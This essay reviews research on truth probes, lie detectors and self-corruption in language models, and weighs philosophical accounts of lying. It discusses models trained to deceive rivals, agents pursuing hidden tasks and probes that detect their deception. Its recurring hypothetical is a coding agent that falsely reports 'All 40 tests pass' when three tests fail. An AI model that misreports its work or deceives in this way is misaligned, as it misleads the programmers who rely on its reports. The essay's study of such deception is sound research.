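In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested whether a truth probe keeps working as a conversation goes on. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model with 27 billion weights. They prepared sets of yes-or-no questions in which "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often. Some questions were about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the subject of a particular conversation. They added each question to the conversation twice, once with "Yes" as the model's answer and once with "No", and recorded the activations at that word, so the probe could score both answers regardless of which one the model would have given.

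They summarised the scores for a set of questions Q as a margin:

margin = Σ_{q∈Q} [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ is the other answer. Suppose the probe scores "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −1 on the question about sound. The question then adds 3 to the margin. If "No" later scores −1 and "Yes" scores 1, it adds −2. Anything that raises both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged, and a general lean towards "Yes" roughly cancels out over a balanced set of questions. The shared yes-or-no direction that Armstrong found therefore can't produce a negative margin by itself.

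In a warm-up experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a probe on general questions in an empty context. They then gave the model a short conversation in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples of reversed answers. The probe's accuracy on general facts in Gemma fell from 99% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. This is unlikely to mean that Gemma had come to represent false claims, such as that sound can travel through a vacuum, as true. The researchers suspected that the probe had picked up which answer the model was supposed to give, which in an empty context is always the true one. For the remaining experiments, they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the fitting data and labelled the answers by the real facts, so that the probe had to find a direction that worked in both settings.

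They then gave Gemma two replayed conversations. In one, a chat model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ends up calling itself a god. In both cases, the margin on questions about the conversation's subject became negative, meaning the probe scored the non-factual answers higher than the factual ones. The margin on general facts stayed roughly the same. The percentage of questions Gemma answered correctly followed a similar pattern.

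| Questions about | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What the model is | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

It is controversial whether language models are conscious, so the change on consciousness is not clearly for the worse. The chakras conversation is a better test, and it also affected some questions outside its subject, such as whether the model is a large language model. The stability of the general facts is partly due to the method, because Lampinen and colleagues, when choosing the layer, considered how well the probe did on general questions after these conversations. But the pattern was similar across the later layers.

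False content had much less effect when the context presented it as fiction. The margin hardly changed after the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma lowered it somewhat, but much less than the conversations did. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin swung back and forth with each change of speaker. So false sentences in the context are not enough to reverse the probe. It also seems to matter whether the context presents them as the position of the character the model is currently playing.

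The result was similar when Gemma wrote the replies itself instead of being shown a replayed conversation. Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation as closely as they could and let Gemma respond, and the margin again became negative.

It is unclear how general these reversals are. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 showed them too, while the 4-billion-weight version showed little reliable change. Qwen3-14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at about chance level even in an empty context, so the researchers couldn't use it to study longer conversations. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a related result for short factual answers. The output of a probe fitted on the first turn, and not refitted, moved with the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept after the user's next message.

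### Role-play that hardly moves the probe

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) reached a different conclusion in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by having models play characters from the past. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted the falsehood that an invisible aether carries light waves, but rejected many others. For each of 15 characters, the researchers collected 120 falsehoods the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics they would have rejected. If playing Darwin changes what a model represents as true, its representations of the falsehoods he believed should become more like its representations of truths.

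They mainly used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Without changing its weights, they either described the character in the prompt or filled the context with up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. They also trained copies of the model on 300 answers written in character. For comparison, they trained another copy on bad medical advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in many other areas.

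The probe scores were rescaled to compare the trained models, so that false statements averaged 0 and true statements averaged 1. After training on a character's answers, models identified themselves as the character 98.4% of the time, but their scores for falsehoods that the character believed rose by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment had a much larger effect on falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. Their scores rose by 0.28, which is still well short of the full distance from false to true. Scores for falsehoods about neutral facts rose by only 0.01.

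Prompts and in-context examples didn't raise the believed falsehoods at all. Sturgeon and colleagues nevertheless report a large "protection gap" for these methods, which can look like evidence that the model had adopted the character's beliefs. The gap is

gap = Δ(believed) − Δ(rejected)

where Δ is the change in the average probe score when the model takes on the character. At one layer, a character prompt lowered the score of the believed falsehoods by 0.91 and that of the rejected ones by 1.88. The gap was therefore −0.91 − (−1.88) = 0.97. Both groups had moved away from "true", and the gap was positive only because the believed falsehoods had moved less. It is also in different units from the lifts of 0.05 and 0.28, because it uses raw probe scores and not fractions of the distance from false to true.

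The prompt also lowered the scores of true statements. Those the character would have accepted fell by 1.61, and simple facts that people have accepted in every period fell by 2.38. A new context can evidently shift all the scores at once, so it is better to compare kinds of statement than to look at one score alone. This comparison weakens the claim that prompting changes very little. The falsehoods the character believed fell by only 0.91, so the gap between them and the truths the character accepted shrank by 0.70. The gap was about 1.5 before the prompt, if the paper's figures for the unprompted model come from the same layer. The prompt may therefore have made the character's false beliefs more similar to truths, as measured by the probe, even though their scores fell.

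Behavioural tests more clearly support the view that role-play is shallow. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a false claim into the model's own turn, then had the user say that many experts disagreed and ask whether the model was sure. The models trained on a character's answers defended the character's false beliefs only 14.2% of the time, and often withdrew them without dropping the character. The misaligned model defended its falsehoods 56% of the time. When a follow-up question depended on the false claim, its answer fitted the claim 82% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the character-trained models. However, defending a claim is not a pure sign of belief, since the misaligned model also often defended falsehoods about neutral facts, whose probe scores had hardly moved.

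These findings conflict less with those of Lampinen and colleagues than they first appear to. In the chakras conversation, Gemma's earlier turns contained a series of strange claims, and the questions were about those claims. The prompt that tells Llama to be Darwin contains no claim about the aether, so that experiment tests the effect of a role more than the effect of the model's earlier false statements. The 0.28 increase came from training, which changes the weights, so it doesn't show what a model with fixed weights can do to itself in a conversation. Both studies also give some reason to think that context alone does not easily change how a model represents established facts.

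The position of the statements probably doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn, where the model hadn't asserted them, but they report that their results didn't change significantly when they used a method that puts the statements in the model's turn.

### When the true answer is also the required answer

Everything so far assumes that a truth probe measures truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that classifying test examples perfectly doesn't establish that a probe measures truth.

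In the experiment, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell allies the true bit and rivals the other one. It answers with a single letter that stands for 0 or 1, under a code that changes every time.

Suppose we fit a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true answer and the required answer are the same in every example, so a probe for truth and a probe for the required answer would be the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the required answer is always the opposite of the true one, which means that

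AUROC(required answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.9 for the required answer. The 0.1 does not show that the model has lost track of the truth.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for deceiving rivals until it gave them a false answer every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals. A probe fitted on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still recoverable. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that.

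Refitting a probe can also create a misleading difference. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions for dealing with rivals, then compared probes refitted on allies for each wording with a single probe fitted on a reference wording and kept frozen. For one wording, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 with rivals and the frozen probe had 0.986 on the same trials, even though both classified every ally trial correctly. Across 14 wordings, the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 and the frozen one from 0.875 to 1.000. Someone who looked only at the refitted probes might conclude that certain instructions invert the model's representation of truth.

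Frozen probes can fail as well. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Jayabahu took a probe fitted on prompts that stated the bit and applied it to one model in this version. Its score fell to 0.282, while a refitted probe scored 1.000.

### How far this undercuts the reversals

Jayabahu's argument explains the opposite-day warm-up well, and Lampinen and colleagues had suspected something similar. The argument applies less directly to their main results. The data they used to fit the probe included opposite-day questions, where the true answer and the required answer differ, so a probe that tracked the required answer would have failed on those examples. They also used one frozen probe throughout each conversation, so refitting can't explain the change. The probe still worked on general facts at the end, which shows that the longer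 context hadn't simply broken it.

But opposite day separates the truth only from what the speaker says. It is an open pretence in which a player says the opposite of what he believes, so the true answer is still the one he believes, as it is in an empty context. The fitting data therefore can't distinguish "true" from "believed by the character who is speaking". The two differ in the chakras conversation, where the character appears to believe its false statements.

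A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would produce the pattern that Lampinen and colleagues found. It would reverse on chakras but not on general facts, about which the character has no unusual views. It would swing back and forth in the argument between two models and change little after a story that nobody presents as true. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversals to the role the model is playing, not to a change in its knowledge.

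The reversals reportedly looked much the same whether or not the fitting data included opposite-day examples. This could mean that the first probe's weakness didn't contribute to the reversals, or that the extra examples didn't fix that weakness.

The evidence still shows that a signal that correlates with truth on ordinary questions reverses when Gemma's answers do, but it is doubtful whether Gemma then represents the false answers as true.

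### Whose beliefs count during role-play?

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to say in advance whose beliefs matter. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a model's default belief as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They checked this by asking each question five times under a plain assistant prompt. They count an answer that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even if it fits the character the model is playing, because a false answer can mislead the user either way.

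Von Klinski and colleagues had three models play 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected the models' own answers. Most existing probes could distinguish these answers from the ordinary assistant's. But every false answer came with a character prompt and every true one with an assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. When the researchers put both the true and false answers under the character prompt, many probes performed much worse. On Gemma 3 27B, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.201.

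Part of the explanation seems to be that the probes track obedience to instructions. In one test, the prompt required an answer in square brackets and the user asked for 7 + 6. The model's turn contained either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, or "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. On Llama 3.3 70B, almost all existing probes tended to score the wrong answers as more truthful than the correct ones.

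Von Klinski and colleagues fitted a new probe on data that included questions where the prompt requires the wrong answer, much like opposite day. When both answers were under the character prompt, the probe scored 0.976 on Llama and 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B. In these experiments, playing a character with false beliefs did not remove the difference between what the character says and what the assistant would say. The Gemma model is the same one whose margin reversed after the chakras conversation, and the fitting data for both probes included examples where the true answer was not the required one.

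The results are still compatible, because all of the role-play was in single-turn conversations, and many turns in character might have an effect that a one-line prompt does not. The new probe also performed worse on some characters, and on Gemma it scored only 0.693 for a wizard from Harry Potter.

Another of their tests comes closer to having a model read its own false statements. The context contained 16 rounds of easy questions, such as whether 7 is a prime number, and most of the answers in the model's turns were wrong because a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers. This history made the model much more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one in the next round, but the new probe still ranked every correct answer above every wrong one in Llama and Gemma 3 27B. However, the experimenters had written the answers in the model's turns and put the correct answer next to each question,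 so the probe may have relied on information in the prompt.

Default belief is useful for testing lie detectors, but it can't show whether a model has corrupted itself within a conversation. The researchers measure it in a separate conversation, which the model's earlier lies can't affect, so a model that had come to fully believe its own false statements would still count as lying.

### What a probe can show about belief

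Hollinsworth and colleagues note that earlier research on lying mostly judged a model's beliefs by common sense or by what the model wrote in a related context. A probe adds evidence from inside the model, but researchers still have to use judgement in choosing which examples to fit it on and deciding what the labels mean.

A probe can recover the truth from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. Jayabahu tested whether models use it by adding a probe's direction to their activations and checking whether their answers changed. In the Gemma-2-9B model that always deceived rivals, the direction that had separated the two bits perfectly made at most 2 out of 1,000 answers truthful. A larger addition changed many answers in Qwen2.5-14B, but the addition was the same whatever the secret bit was, so it may only have favoured one answer over the other.

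The effect of such a push can also depend on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" in an empty context. After the chakras conversation, pushing the model in the same direction made it more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras.

The prompt in Jayabahu's main experiment states the secret bit, so a probe that recovers the bit may be detecting a copy of it, which wouldn't show that the model worked it out or believes it. When an instructed Gemma model had to infer the bit instead, a probe fitted on both allies and rivals did no better than chance up to layer 16 but scored 1.000 in deeper layers, which suggests that the model had computed the answer. But none of the models Jayabahu tested on this version deceived rivals reliably, so these results don't show what happens to an inferred truth when a model consistently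 lies about it.

The most convincing evidence that a model had come to believe its own lie would be agreement between several measures. A probe would have to distinguish truth from the required answer and from the current character's views. The model would also have to give the false answer to a neutral question, and rely on it in tasks where keeping up the story brought no benefit. Sturgeon and colleagues combined a probe with tests of behaviour, but they supplied the false statements themselves.

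The agent that misreported its tests learned how many had failed only from the log, so it would matter whether the log was still in the context. If it was, a probe could probably still recover the three failures, though perhaps only because they are recorded in the log. If the log was gone, there might be nothing left to recover. Gemma, by contrast, learned in training that sound can't travel through a vacuum, and a conversation can't delete that fact from its weights.

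## Does it matter that the model itself said it, or that it was a lie?

If the agent that misreported its tests becomes less accurate or less honest later in the conversation, lying may not be the cause. The agent reads its own false report as text, and a false sentence from the programmer or a faulty tool might do the same damage. The case would then look like contamination by bad text in the context, regardless of who put it there.

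One reply to this argument is that a model corrupts itself if it told the lie and would have been better off telling the truth, regardless of what other texts could have done to it. Similarly, someone who poisons his own well and drinks from it has poisoned himself, even though the same poison from a neighbour would have made him just as ill.

The reply shows that authorship can matter even when it makes no difference to the mechanism, but it doesn't show that lying matters. Someone who knocks poison into his well by accident has still poisoned himself. If an honest miscount would have harmed the agent's later answers as much as its lie did, then the report did harm because it was false, and the agent's knowledge that it was false didn't add to the harm.

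For Plato and Arendt, that might be enough, because the damage they describe is a false belief the liar ends up holding. Aristotle's account needs more, because if dispositions come from similar activities, only lying could make someone a liar, and honest mistakes could at most make him careless. So it helps to compare the same falsehood from different speakers, and a lie with an honest mistake.

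### Falsehoods from the model and from the user

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) compared errors in a model's earlier turns with errors in the user's message. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one version, the user asked for a solution and suggested a wrong one. In the other, the model appeared to have given a wrong solution in five earlier turns, and the user asked again without having corrected it. The researchers wrote these turns, but for coding and spatial reasoning they generally used mistakes the model had made when it tried the problem on its own.

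On coding problems, wrong solutions lowered accuracy by 36% on average when they appeared in the model's turns and by 45% when the user suggested them. On spatial reasoning, the figures were 37% and 39%. The researchers also asked the models for a yes or no on 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to monitor employees with tracking tools. The models departed from their usual answer less than 5% of the time without any prompting, 28% of the time when the opposite answer appeared in their own earlier turn, and 18% of the time when the user supported the opposite answer.

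These comparisons are uneven, because the one on coding problems compares five repetitions by the model with one suggestion by the user, and repetition affects performance. Averaged over six sets of questions, one planted mistake in the model's turns lowered the performance of three smaller models by 10 to 42%, depending on the model, and five mistakes lowered it by 24 to 62%. The coding problems were also ones that each model had failed on its first attempt, so the losses there may not be typical.

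Which speaker has more influence also depends on the model. On a set of graduate-level questions, Nam and colleagues measured what share of a model's wrong answers repeated the planted one. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share was 58% after two mistakes in its own turns and 89% after a single mistake by the user. For Qwen3-4B, it was 87% after the model's own mistakes and 47% after the user's.

A model can also notice a mistake and correct it, and here the speaker makes a clearer difference. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn and let the model continue. For example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the text "The answer is 3" follows, either as the user's words or as the model's. Tsui measured the difference as a blind spot:

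blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

One model gave the right final answer to 90.6% of simple questions when the error came from the user and to 46.2% when the error appeared in the model's own turn. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.462/0.906, or about 49%, where zero would mean that the speaker made no difference.

Across 14 models not trained to reason, the average blind spot was 64.5%. These models often failed to correct errors that appeared to be their own, even when they had the knowledge to do so. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some were slightly better at correcting errors in their own turn. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because ordinary examples of assistant answers rarely contain a mistake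 followed by a correction.

In Tsui's experiment, a model that finds the error in its own turn is partway through an answer and can stop, while a model that finds it in the user's message has to write a reply. Tsui notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of whose turn contains the error, and so claims only an effect of conversational role, not of authorship.

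The effect was much smaller for errors that models had really made. When their own uncorrected errors were presented as someone else's, models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. An agent that lies about a log it has read correctly does know the right count, so it resembles the models given planted errors that they could recognise, for which the speaker mattered a lot.

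Models also change an answer less often when it is presented as their own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, sometimes told it what another model had supposedly answered, and then let it change its answer. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible in the context, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". Showing the answer made little difference when they attributed it to another model.

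But Gemma didn't always stick to what was in its own turn. In a second task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It abandoned these planted answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. The model seems more likely to stick to a false statement in its own turn when it can't easily check the statement.

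False text therefore doesn't always have the same effect. Models treat text in their own turns differently from text in the user's, though not always in the same direction. But researchers supplied most of the false text in the model's turns, so these experiments test the effect of labeling text as the model's, whether or not the model wrote it.

### Changes without any falsehood of the model's own

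Text can also change a model's answers when the model hasn't lied or made a mistake. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them something to do, and asked the same question again. They measured stated beliefs by the answer the model chose, and behaviour by what it did in a task where each option implied a position. For example, the model's choice of restaurant could be consistent or inconsistent with support for veganism.

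In one condition, two models debated a moral dilemma or whether to comply with a risky request. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%, compared with 24.9% and 40.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A model in a debate writes about half of the text it later reads, so this condition doesn't show whether its own arguments or its opponent's had more influence.

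Experiments in which models read text written by others avoid that ambiguity. Geng and colleagues gave models up to 80,000 words by or about political thinkers and asked 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions and 23.3% of its choices in tasks. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 6.7% and 15.6%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two answers to the same question, but stated positions tended to move towards the politics of the text.

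The researchers also blanked out the sentences most relevant to each survey question. On conservative material, Grok 4 shifted as much without the 200 most relevant sentences as it had with the full text, but on progressive material it shifted less. At least some of the influence therefore seems to come from a text's general tenor rather than its particular claims.

These examples show that a model's answers and actions can change a lot without any lie. They aren't examples of corruption, since a change of mind about gun control isn't clearly for the worse. They support the contamination argument only in part, because they don't rule out that a model's own lies can corrupt it. But a change after a lie is weak evidence that the lie caused it until one has compared the conversation with a similar one in which the model was honest.

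### Can a model recognise its own words?

If a model could tell its own statements from words someone else had put in its turn, authorship might affect what it does next. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models (2026)* describes a test of this on Claude models. The researchers showed the model a sentence and asked which word came to mind. They then put a random word in its turn as the answer and asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually said, correctly, that it was an accident.

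The researchers could also make Claude Opus 4.1 less likely to disown the forced word, such as "bread", by adding an activation pattern that represents the word to the model's processing of the earlier sentence. In the published examples, the model then made up a reason for having thought of the word. Adding the same pattern after the forced answer didn't have this effect. Whether the model disowns a word seems to depend partly on whether its earlier activations look like a plan to say it.

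Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a less obvious form of recognition, in how confidently a model continues a text. They measured this by the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

H = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability of token v. A model that gives two tokens a probability of 50% each has an entropy of about 0.69, using natural logarithms. If it gives one 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. Five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by the other four, and each had the lowest average entropy on its own answers. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 for models with around 70 billion weights and close to zero for models with around 2 billion.

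None of this requires the model to remember writing the text. Text gives the same keys and values whether the model wrote it or someone pasted it in, so the model can't detect who wrote it, only how well it fits what the model would have written.

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested how Llama-3.1-70B makes this judgement when asked. They told it to think of a food and explain why that food was interesting, wrote "Haggis is" at the start of its answer, and asked it whether someone else had begun the answer. In five subject areas where short openings worked reliably, the model gave a probability of between 56% and 99% that someone had. The researchers then replaced the keys and values stored for the user's request with those from a request to describe haggis. The probability fell below 1% in four of the areas and to 16% in the fifth.

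The swap also worked in reverse. When the model had chosen its own topic, replacing the stored request could make it deny having begun the answer itself. This happened in all eight subject areas at some point in the response, and the swap could work even after the model had finished answering. When asked, the model apparently compares the text in its turn with a plan stored at the user's words. It can therefore be wrong about its own authorship in both directions, much as people can misjudge where a memory came from.

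Suppose someone forces the agent to write "All 40 tests pass". If the agent would very probably have written this anyway, it can't tell the forced report from one of its own. If it would have reported the three failures, the forced sentence fits its plans badly, and the agent may notice. Authorship can therefore matter indirectly, because a model's own statements usually fit its plans and other people's often don't.

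This is also a reason to be cautious about experiments with planted falsehoods. Asvin G. and Lindsey warn that a model behaves differently after words that someone else wrote for it than it does naturally. Planted mistakes may have less effect than real ones if the model treats them as foreign, or they may do more damage by putting it in an unfamiliar position. Asvin G. and Lindsey also used only simple prompts, so it is unclear how well agents recognise their own text when their contexts mix it with files and tool results.

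### A lie and an honest mistake

None of these experiments compares a lie with an honest mistake in the same words. But for some systems, we can answer part of the question from how the model works.

In one run of the test-report example, the agent notes in its reasoning that three tests fail and decides not to report them. In another, it misreads the log and concludes in its reasoning that every test passed. In both runs, it then writes "All 40 tests pass". If the chat template removes old reasoning before the next turn, as some templates do, the two contexts will contain the same text. The software computes the keys and values from this shortened text, so they are also the same in both runs, apart from rounding. From then on, the agent's behaviour can't depend on whether its report was a lie or a mistake.

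In such a system, the contamination argument is right about lying but wrong about authorship. The agent wrote the false report, which may still harm it, but an honest mistake would have done the same harm. It would be odd to call this corruption in Aristotle's sense, because the agent has had no more practice in lying than one that misread the log.

The agent might infer that it lied, because it can still see a clear log, a report that contradicts the log, and a remark from the programmer that gives a motive. But an outsider would make the same inference from the same transcript, and the agent would make it even if the report had been an honest mistake.

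If the template keeps the reasoning, the two contexts differ, because the liar's contains the correct count and the decision to hide it. The correct count could help the agent, since the report gives a false one. The decision to hide it could do harm if the model treats the context as evidence about what sort of agent is writing, because a recorded decision to deceive is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a wrong number alone.

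The way Hollinsworth and colleagues collected lies gives some support to the harmful possibility. Models seldom lie spontaneously, so for part of their dataset the researchers generated long transcripts in which an assistant behaves disreputably, then had a model write the final turn. The model often lied. Disreputable conduct in the context can evidently lead to a new lie, which is closer to what Aristotle had in mind than a wrong sum. But the method doesn't require the model to have chosen the earlier conduct itself, so a dishonest history that someone else made up may work as well as a real one. The method also doesn't include a comparison with a history of only honest mistakes.

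### Is the second telling still a lie?

When the programmer asks for a release note, the agent may repeat that all 40 tests passed. This is a second lie only if the agent still believes the claim is false, and its belief may have changed since the report.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition of a knowing falsehood allows for this, because it ties belief to the context before the response, which includes the model's reasoning. The statement doesn't have to be false. If an agent wrongly believed that all the tests had passed and claimed under pressure that three had failed, its claim would count as a knowing falsehood even though it was true.

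The release note's context differs from the report's because it contains the report itself and may have lost the log, the reasoning or both. The table shows how these differences probably affect the repeated claim.

| Still in the context with the false report | What the agent probably takes to be true | The repeated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Log and reasoning | Three tests fail | A lie |
| Reasoning only | Three tests fail | A lie |
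| Log only | Three fail if it consults the log, none if it relies on its report | A lie or an error |
| Neither | All 40 tests pass | An error |

The agent that still has the log but not its reasoning is the hardest to classify. If clear evidence in the context establishes belief, its release note contains a knowing falsehood. But the agent may have taken the number from its own report without consulting the log again. If it answers "three" to the neutral question, that indicates the release note was a lie, while "none" suggests that the report has replaced the log as its source.

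Kumaran and colleagues' results are consistent with either answer. Gemma usually kept its own visible answer when the question was hard, and usually dropped a planted one that was plainly wrong. Three failures are easy to check in a short log that ends with a count of them, but not when they are somewhere in the middle of thousands of lines of output.

If both the log and the reasoning are gone, the agent has no reason to doubt its report. It repeats the false count in good faith, and the original lie misleads the programmer a second time. Kant would not consider this a second offence, since the agent now says what it believes. Plato would consider it a change for the worse, because the agent now believes a falsehood that it had previously only stated. On Baima's reading, though, a wrong number is not the kind of false belief that Plato feared most.

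The agent wrote the false report, but the software contributed to this change by deleting the log and the reasoning that would have corrected it. One can still say that the lie caused the damage, because an honest report would have survived the same deletion and left the agent with the right count.

The programmer might also ask about the report directly, with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Hollinsworth and colleagues built most of their dataset around such questions, with honest and dishonest replies following both honest and dishonest answers. An agent that says "Yes" after a lie lies again only if it believes its earlier answer was false. If it has lost the log and its reasoning, it says "Yes" sincerely. If asked how it arrived at the count, it would then have to reconstruct an explanation from the remaining text, and it might invent one, as Claude did for words it had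 never chosen.

Sometimes more remains after the reasoning is removed. In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues told agents to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't requested, filled in both "Yes" and "No" as answers, and compared a probe's scores for the two. Their strongest probes identified steps that served the hidden task with an AUROC of up to 0.987. On Qwen3.5-397B, whose template had removed the earlier reasoning, these probes did better than a second model that read a record of the agent's actions.

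Those agents still had their secret instructions and a record of what they had done, so they were like an agent that keeps the log. The researchers also wrote the agents' answers, so the result doesn't show what the agents would have said themselves. An agent whose context holds only its own false report would be much harder to catch, because a detector that looks for statements the model disbelieves wouldn't find any.

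## Is a change in the context a change in the model?

Suppose the agent's false report spoiled its release note, and an honest report would not have. Someone could still deny that the agent corrupted itself, because the report only added a sentence to the context, and the agent read that sentence as it would any other. On this view, the agent is like the clerk with the false figure in his ledger, who is as good a clerk as before.

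### The model as a fixed function

Mathematically, a frozen model is a function. Let f_W(c) be the probabilities that a model with weights W gives to each possible next token after a context c. Training sets W, and W determines f_W(c) for every possible context, including those nobody has written yet. When the agent adds "All 40 tests pass" to the conversation, c becomes longer and f_W gives a different output. The function stays the same, just as a calculator does when it shows 5 for 2 + 3 and then 9 for 4 + 5.

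This view is hardest to dismiss when applied to dispositions. Before the programmer opened the conversation, it was already true that a model with these weights, given this log, this false report and this request, would write a false release note with a certain probability. Anyone with a copy of the weights could have found this out by running the model on the same text. So the lie didn't create a tendency to write false release notes, but only the circumstances in which a tendency from training appears. On this view, the agent can't acquire a disposition during a conversation, just as Aristotle's stone can't be trained to rise. If it lies more readily after one lie, it already had that disposition before the conversation began.

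In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context while its weights stay the same. Researchers disagree about whether the examples teach the model anything or only help it retrieve an ability it already had. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dispute. Min and colleagues (2022) gave the examples random labels and found that performance did not fall dramatically, which suggests that the examples mainly indicate which familiar task to do. But Wei and colleagues (2024) found that larger models do start to learn from switched labels.

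A defender of the fixed-function view can accept both results, because training also determined how a model would respond to switched labels. But for the same reason, no experiment could count against the disposition argument, since it is true of every function, whether the function learns a great deal from its context or doesn't use it at all.

### Dispositions to change

People, too, have standing dispositions to change through what they do. Someone who would become a habitual liar after telling twenty lies has that disposition before he tells the first, but telling them still makes him a habitual liar. Similarly, a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, but it still changes when it breaks.

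The word "disposition" covers two things here. Before the false report, the agent tends to answer "three" to the neutral question about failing tests. It may also tend to stop answering "three" once it has reported that every test passed. If so, the lie triggers the second tendency, and the first disappears. Let q be the neutral question, c₀ the context before the lie and c₁ the context after it. Then f_W(c₀, q) favours "three" and f_W(c₁, q) favours "none", although f_W is the same function in both cases. If we hold the context fixed and vary only the question, c₀ and c₁ give us two different functions. The mathematics does not determine which of these functions we should call "the model".

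We could describe a person in the same way, with a table of what he would do after every possible course of life. If his brain obeys deterministic laws, that table was complete when he was born. If a complete table ruled out change, he could not become a liar or change in any other way. The disposition argument therefore proves too much if it rests only on the fact that training settled the model's responses in advance.

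The parallel with people does fail in one respect. The table only describes a person, whereas a model's weights are a file, and anyone can check that it is identical before and after the conversation. When people learn, the connections between their nerve cells change, and these are the closest thing in a brain to a model's weights. So someone who grows used to lying changes in the part that produces his behaviour, and the agent does not. This is a better reason for saying that the agent stays the same, but it does not concern dispositions, and it holds only if the weights are the whole of the model, which is the point in dispute.

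Selecting a disposition probably changes a model, too. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in its first round of training, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. Part of their evidence comes from Chen and colleagues (2025), who studied persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. Both training data and examples of the trait in the context can move a model along these directions.

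A lie in the context may only select a character that the model could already play, but that is a poor reason for saying that the lie changes nothing. Some training also seems to work by selection, and it still changes the model. For example, training that turns a helpful assistant malicious alters the weights but may only select an existing character, and few people would say that it changes nothing. Marks and colleagues think it too strong to treat all later training as selection, partly because small models trained on hard chess puzzles appear to gain abilities from scratch.

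### The context as working memory

A model's weights produce text only when a computer runs them on some input. On the opposing view, the agent is the running system, which includes both the weights and the context, and the context is its working memory. A false sentence in the context would then already be part of the agent's mind, rather than just text the agent reads.

In psychology, working memory is the system that briefly holds a small amount of information while a person uses it. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed an influential model of it in 1974. Someone who adds 47 and 38 in his head must keep the carried 1 in working memory while he adds the tens. If he loses it, he gets 75, and we say he made a mistake, not that something misled him. The context does a similar job for a language model: it is temporary and limited in size, and the model's next step depends on what it contains.

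But a context differs greatly from human working memory, and in some ways is more like a written transcript. Nelson Cowan (2001) estimated that people can hold only about four items at once if they can't rehearse or group them. They also lose these items within seconds. A context can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens word for word, and these don't fade. Other people can also write in it, as the programmer does with every message.

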